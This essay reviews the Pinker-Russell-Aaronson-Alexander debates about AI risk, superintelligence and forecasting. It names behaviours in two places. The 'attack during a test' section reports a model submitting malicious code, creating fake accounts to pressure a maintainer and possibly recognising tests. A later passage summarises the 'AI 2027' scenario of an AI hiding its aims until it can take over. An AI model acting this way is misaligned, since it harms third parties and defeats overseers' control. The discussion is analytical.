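Pinker's claim about foolish designers is stronger. He granted in 2020 that a super-optimizer with a single goal would be a menace, but said nobody sensible would give such a thing power. Russell replied that LeCun had told him only someone extremely stupid would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about optimizing for clicks, LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years ago because it was the incorrect objective. So competent engineers do make this mistake. They also noticed and corrected it, as Pinker would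 expect, though they didn't have to overcome resistance from the system.

### Bridges that don't fall down

Pinker expects engineers to make AI safe as they develop it. In 2015 he wrote that this would take only the common sense that went into table saws and space heaters, because progress would be slow and humans would be "wielding the screwdriver at every stage". In 2018 he cited in support Russell's remark that civil engineers have no special name for "building bridges that don't fall down", since to them that is just building bridges. Pinker concluded that, likewise, AI that is beneficial rather than dangerous is simply AI.

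In 2020 Pinker repeated the line to Russell, saying only that it came from an interview. Russell didn't dispute the wording, but his own writing shows that he meant it as a demand for reform, while Pinker quotes it as if it described current practice. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls for "a change in the definition of AI itself", so that the field aims at machines that are provably beneficial to humans instead of machines that optimize whatever objective they receive. In 2019 Russell called the latter approach, the standard model, "simply bad engineering". Civil engineers already consider staying up part of what a bridge is. Russell wants AI researchers to think of safety in the same way and believes that they don't yet.

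Russell also objects to Pinker's appeal to the "culture of safety in advanced societies". Russell says that culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail and finding ways to prevent it. For example, a nuclear engineer asks what would happen if molten sodium leaked into the water on the turbine side. In Russell's view, relying on this culture while discouraging such questions defeats its purpose. The culture sometimes fails even when people ask them, as it did at Fukushima.

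Russell is not convinced that testing would be enough either. He points out that Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault that made some answers wrong. Testing a superintelligent system would be much harder, because its safety depends on everything it might do in the world.

Pinker replied that he supports the safety mindset, but that engineers don't normally speculate about how humanity might end. He compared AI doom to the possible evolution of "toxic killer gerbils", which would also merit study if any nonzero chance of extinction were enough. Russell said that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year breeding the gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was wise.

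Pinker conceded that perhaps he had overestimated the common sense of the AI community and that it did need warnings about super-optimizers. Russell conceded that he didn't find it "particularly plausible that we will be destroyed by superintelligent AI". He expected early warnings, after which people would either learn to make AI safe or severely restrict it. His 2020 forecast was therefore fairly close to Pinker's, but it assumed that people would act on the warnings.

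### An attack during a test

An incident in July 2026 gave both sides a more concrete case to debate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of advanced models when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

In an investigation AISI published in October, its researchers replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When they asked the model separately, its answers often described attacking as harmful. This is a problem for Pinker's claim that a smart enough machine would do what people mean, because the model could recognize the harm and still did not reliably avoid it.

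Several facts limit what can be concluded from the incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the testers deliberately made conditions permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to Cyber Daily, they had also set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more transgressive methods. They hadn't told the models not to deceive people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer refused the code and that AISI found no resulting harm.

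It is also unclear what the model believed was real. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute as saying in August that the evidence on this presented "a mixed picture". A model that believes it is in an exercise may behave differently elsewhere. The October replays weaken the excuse that the model thought it was in an exercise, but they don't rule it out, since a model can disbelieve what testers tell it.

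The incident supports part of Russell's argument. A system that couldn't complete its task by legitimate means turned to illegitimate ones, though nobody had given it a desire for power. The incident is not evidence for the most worrying step in the coffee robot argument, that the robot would prevent people from switching it off, because the model wasn't trying to do that.

Skeptics think the public has drawn the wrong lesson from such incidents. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, interviews Kaplan, who earned a doctorate in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford. Kaplan calls it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will come alive, realize that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity. He thinks the public should worry about nearer risks such as cybersecurity. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) similarly objects that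 calling software "rogue" treats it as a person and hides the real issues.

Kaplan is right that when an AI carries out an attack to complete a test task, this isn't a sign of resentment or of a plan against humanity. But Russell's argument doesn't depend on AI being resentful or even conscious, so rejecting the story of an AI uprising doesn't refute it.

Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, comes closer to answering Russell. Gyges blames such incidents on people who weren't watching their systems, and points out that today's AI needs electricity, hardware and constant maintenance from humans, who can unplug it. This dependence is a good reason to doubt that current models could take over. It is less reassuring about future systems, because people would have to notice trouble in time and the AI would have to be unable to stop them. AISI's security team noticed this attack because of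 unusual data transfers out of its research systems.

Later results from AISI are mixed. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In the October replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, which may mean developers can train the behavior away. But the newer models' output also included more frequent statements that they were in a test, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing the test.

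## Whether AI would become capable enough, and whose predictions held up

An AI with the wrong goals can do only as much harm as its abilities allow. Pinker thinks no AI will ever have the all-round ability that takeover scenarios require, because he believes no such ability exists. His critics reply that he has underestimated one generation of AI after another.

### A contraption of gadgets

In his 2018 article for Popular Science, Pinker calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each of them software for pursuing certain goals in a certain domain. Humans have gadgets for finding food, making friends and charming mates. Computers have some that humans lack, such as programs that simulate the climate. Pinker sees no single scale of intelligence running from animals through humans to future machines, so he thinks it makes no sense to ask when AI will "exceed human-level intelligence".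 He calls the concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, "barely coherent".

The AI of the time was consistent with this view. An image-captioning program captioned a photograph of a plane about to crash "An airplane is parked on the tarmac", and programs that played video games failed when the scoring rules changed slightly.

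Pinker also argues that the world limits what any mind can know. People learn by forming explanations and testing them, one domain at a time, and a faster processor doesn't make the tests run faster. Even an AI that wanted power, he argues, would remain an "impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. He borrows an example from computer scientist Ramez Naam to argue against "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself so fast that nobody could stop it. In the example, a superintelligent AI instantly designs a better chip for itself, but manufacturing the chip still takes a factory, a lot of energy and materials from all over the world.

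### Newton and the mammoth

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, admired *Enlightenment Now* and thought more ordinary dangers would arrive before AI did. But in *Review of Steven Pinker’s Enlightenment Now*, he was unconvinced by the book's arguments about AI. He thought Pinker's separation of intelligence from motives clashed with Pinker's claim that a smart machine would do what people meant.

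Aaronson accepted that special-purpose modules exist, such as a cat's hunting instincts. He thought it equally clear that a general problem-solving ability exists, and that Newton had more of it than a dull person, who has more than a chicken. The width of the birth canal and the food available to our ancestors limited the size of Newton's brain. Aaronson saw no reason to think Newton came anywhere near the limits physics sets.

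Pinker argued that the physical world would hold an AI back. In reply, Aaronson imagined a mammoth looking over the first humans. It might have reasoned that they were clever but much smaller, and that cleverness alone doesn't kill anyone. In the short run it would have been right. The analogy shows that physical obstacles can delay a more intelligent rival without stopping it. But early humans had hands and found their own food, whereas AI runs on power stations that people own, so the analogy answers Pinker's point about physical limits better than his point about cooperation.

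### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

By 2022 the argument had moved to scaling, which means improving AI models by training larger ones on more data with more computing power. The most famous example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3. That June, Aaronson (2022) published an essay by Pinker and a reply to it under the title *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*

Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, because the same basketball strategy can be smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules. He expected "just better and better gadgets", not superintelligence. Andrew Gauthier, a reader commenting on the post, objected that Pinker had confused the strategy with the player, since one player can work out both strategies and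 can also drive a car and empty a dishwasher.

Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence and offered an example instead. In it, a computer simulates Einstein's brain neuron by neuron and runs it a thousand times faster, so that a year of thought takes less than nine hours. Starting from the physics of 1904, the simulation would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If it could talk with fast copies of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, and they with each other, ordinary humans would have little intellectual work left to do. Aaronson didn't expect anyone to build AI this way. He meant the example to show that something most people would call superintelligent is possible in principle, which leaves only the engineering question of whether anyone can build it.

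Pinker replied that Einstein was not brilliant at everything, since he went astray in quantum physics and thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Pinker also argued that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold." He reasoned that experiments would still take as long as before, and that speed helps little with hard searches because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra unit of complexity doubled the number of theories, for example, a blind search running a thousand times faster would get only about ten units further, since ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024.

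Aaronson called the argument about searching a "switcheroo", because the simulated Einstein already has Einstein's talent for knowing where to look. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist closer to Pinker's view, had a better objection, which was that speeding up a mediocre scientist from 1910 a thousandfold would produce thousands of mediocre papers. Genius is therefore not mainly a matter of speed, and nobody knows how much more Einstein would have found with a thousand years to think.

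The argument about experiments is Pinker's best, but it applies to some fields much more than others. Mateus Araújo, another commenter, pointed out that physicists had the theoretical basis for special relativity by 1862, 43 years before Einstein published it. Mathematical research needs no laboratory, unlike cancer drug development, which needs clinical trials. In the comments, Aaronson gave "prove the Riemann hypothesis" as an example of a narrow goal that people might give an AI, and this famous conjecture about prime numbers was proved with the help of AI in November 2026.

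### IQ and superpowers

Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, then asked why an AI couldn't have more *g* than any human. Psychologists use this number, the basis of IQ, to summarize the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The question was awkward for Pinker because he has long defended *g*.

In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, which Aaronson published that July, Pinker answered that IQ is "completely irrelevant to AI" because it measures differences among humans, within the narrow range they occupy. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. A car with a more powerful engine may well have a better sound system too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and extrapolating it won't produce a supervehicle. Computers have beaten people at some parts of IQ tests, such as recalling strings of digits,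 since the 1970s. He thought "superintelligence" was like Superman's "superpowers", a bundle of abilities that exist together only in the imagination.

Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century skeptic could have said the same about a single device for talking to friends, playing music and doing difficult calculations. A general-purpose computer does all three, though they seem to have nothing in common.

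Aaronson also pointed out that language models had learned mathematics in much the same order as human students. They mastered arithmetic first and then word problems, but still did badly in elite competitions. Aaronson thought this would be a bizarre coincidence unless the models were gaining something like general mathematical ability. It may be less bizarre than that, because hard problems contain easier ones, so any learner would probably master them in roughly that order. But Aaronson was right to expect progress in elite competitions, and AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad three years later.

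### The letters of 2026

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued in 2022 that scaling would fix language models' silly mistakes. In September 2026, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined on September 26 in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called such debates a spectator sport and said bets should be about verifiable predictions, not persuading an audience. He apologized for any offense but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous".

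The first of Pinker's four arguments was about mechanisms. He wrote that an intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered on October 6 that his case needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will pass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no reason for it to do so just below the human level. He also cites studies that found something like *g* in rats and primates, and says the AI models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

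Pinker's comparison with cars partly answers the point about AI models. Newer models have generally had more data and computing power, so they could be better at everything even if their abilities came from separate mechanisms. But this doesn't help him much, because if every mechanism improves with each generation, the whole system could still end up outdoing people at nearly everything. Alexander's argument also has a gap, because not knowing where progress will level off isn't evidence that it will continue far beyond human ability.

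Pinker published a much longer reply on November 23. Its first section is called "Really? Really?", the question Alexander had wanted to ask him on stage. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a parody in Rand's voice, reports that Pinker calls Alexander's estimates of the odds of extinction "moods with decimal points" and that both men think AI is dangerous and needs regulation. Pinker thinks AI's need for human-made chips and electricity protects against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over power to the machines.

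"AI 2027", the forecast that Alexander coauthored, describes how an AI might escape this dependence. In the scenario, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment, and it provides cures for most diseases and ends poverty. It has covered the prairies with factories and solar panels before it kills anyone. Pinker's safeguard therefore lasts only as long as people control what the AI needs.

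### What became of the bias explanation

Pinker's explanation of why people believe in AI doom has shifted since 2018. In his 2019 answer to critics, he still accused journalists of exploiting availability bias, but he explained fear of AI with a thought experiment from Rodney Brooks. If someone handed Isaac Newton an iPhone, Newton might guess that it could run forever without charging, or turn lead into gold, because he wouldn't know its limits. Brooks thinks people make the same mistake about distant future technology.

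Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker blaming a "bad epistemic habit" in the community that worries about AI. He said its members start with a couple of assumptions and add one dubious assumption after another. This criticizes their arguments as well as their psychology, since a chain of steps is less likely to hold than any single step. If a case for doom needed five steps, each 80 percent likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold would be 33 percent, but at 30 percent each it would be about 0.2 percent. The criticism therefore depends on which steps are dubious and how dubious they are.

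In late November, Shermer (2026) presented an interview with Pinker, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, about whether intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means and where precise-sounding odds of extinction come from. Pinker's phrase about moods keeps the fifth step of his original argument, that such odds only reflect how confident someone feels. The sixth step, that news and memory raise the odds people give, no longer seems central to his case.

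### Whose predictions held up

Alexander also accuses Pinker of doubting, each time a new GPT came out, that AI would get much more intelligent. Much of this is fair. In 2018 Pinker wrote that he knew of no projects to build AGI, which he thought would be "commercially dubious". In April of that year, OpenAI published a charter saying it would try to build AGI.

In 2019 Pinker endorsed the view that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on huge numbers of examples, had "hit a wall". He expected further progress to need new algorithms, probably with explicit representations of knowledge. He complained that a translation network couldn't answer questions about the sentences it translated. Today's language models, which are also deep neural networks, can translate sentences and answer questions about them.

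The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at problems such as adding one trophy to two already on a table. In the June 2022 debate, Pinker wrote that larger models might avoid their predecessors' blunders, "though I doubt it". His reason was that they lacked a model of the world. GPT-4 solved the trophy problem easily. By October 2026, Alexander could cite an internal OpenAI model that had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

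In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2023), Pinker said of ChatGPT, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Whether it has depends on the measure. METR, a research group, measures AI models by how long the hardest software tasks they can complete would take a person, and in 2025 it found that this length had been doubling about every seven months. Skeptics had reasons for doubt. The computer scientist Boaz Barak commented on the 2022 debate that the cost of training rises roughly with the square of a model's size, so a model 100 times larger costs about 10,000 times as much to train.

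Pinker did better on self-driving cars. He was right in 2018 that they weren't ready for city streets. In July 2022 he thought AI was "years if not decades away" from surpassing human drivers, and admitted that he would once have predicted it sooner. Aaronson thought the best prototypes were already nearly as safe as people, but expected rare, weird crashes to frighten the public and slow adoption. He teased Pinker that this was the theme of Pinker's own books. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week and have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California barred them from freeways in November, after several drove into a construction closure. AI took years rather than decades to surpass human drivers on city streets, but freeways are still a problem.

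Pinker has also been right so far to doubt "foom", the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence. AI has improved over several years through a series of models, though companies increasingly use AI to build the next one.

People who took AI more seriously than Pinker have also made mistakes. In a comment reproduced in New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), Aaronson admitted having "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". Aaronson had once thought the idea that enough computing power would bring human-level AI was one of the stupidest theses ever. Alexander's prediction about scaling held up well. But when Alexander and Marcus made bets about what AI would do by 2030, their probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric did.

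"AI 2027" is harder to score because it contains more than one date. When it appeared in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for advanced AI to arrive, but their median estimates were somewhat later. A forecaster could, for example, give 2027 a 15 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think advanced AI will probably arrive after 2030. The extinction comes in mid-2030, and only in one of the scenario's two endings. Pinker mentions that 2027 is six weeks away just after discussing the odds of extinction, so a hasty reader could mistake 2027 for the predicted date of extinction. Neither date has arrived, so the forecast has not yet succeeded or failed.

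Alexander estimates that AI has between a one in five and a one in three chance of wiping out humanity. Pinker remarks that this is higher than the betting-market odds of Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Those bets will be settled in 2028, when people who bet wrongly will lose money, but Alexander's estimate has no date by which it can be settled.

### From capability to extinction

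Pinker's mistakes are a good reason to distrust arguments that AI can't do something because of the way it works, including his argument that nothing could be superintelligent. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. To wipe out humanity, an AI would have to be extremely capable, pursue a goal that conflicts with human survival, and overcome people's efforts to stop it. An AI's proof of a famous conjecture is evidence of capability, but someone impressed by it could still expect people to keep AI under control.

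The fact that AI hasn't killed everyone yet is weak evidence too. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by the end of 2050 at 30 percent, with an equal risk each year, and another puts it at 0.1 percent. The first person still gives humanity about a 98.5 percent chance of surviving 2027, so surviving that year should shift the odds toward the second person by a factor of only about 1.015. Surviving through 2050 would shift them by a total factor of about 1.4.
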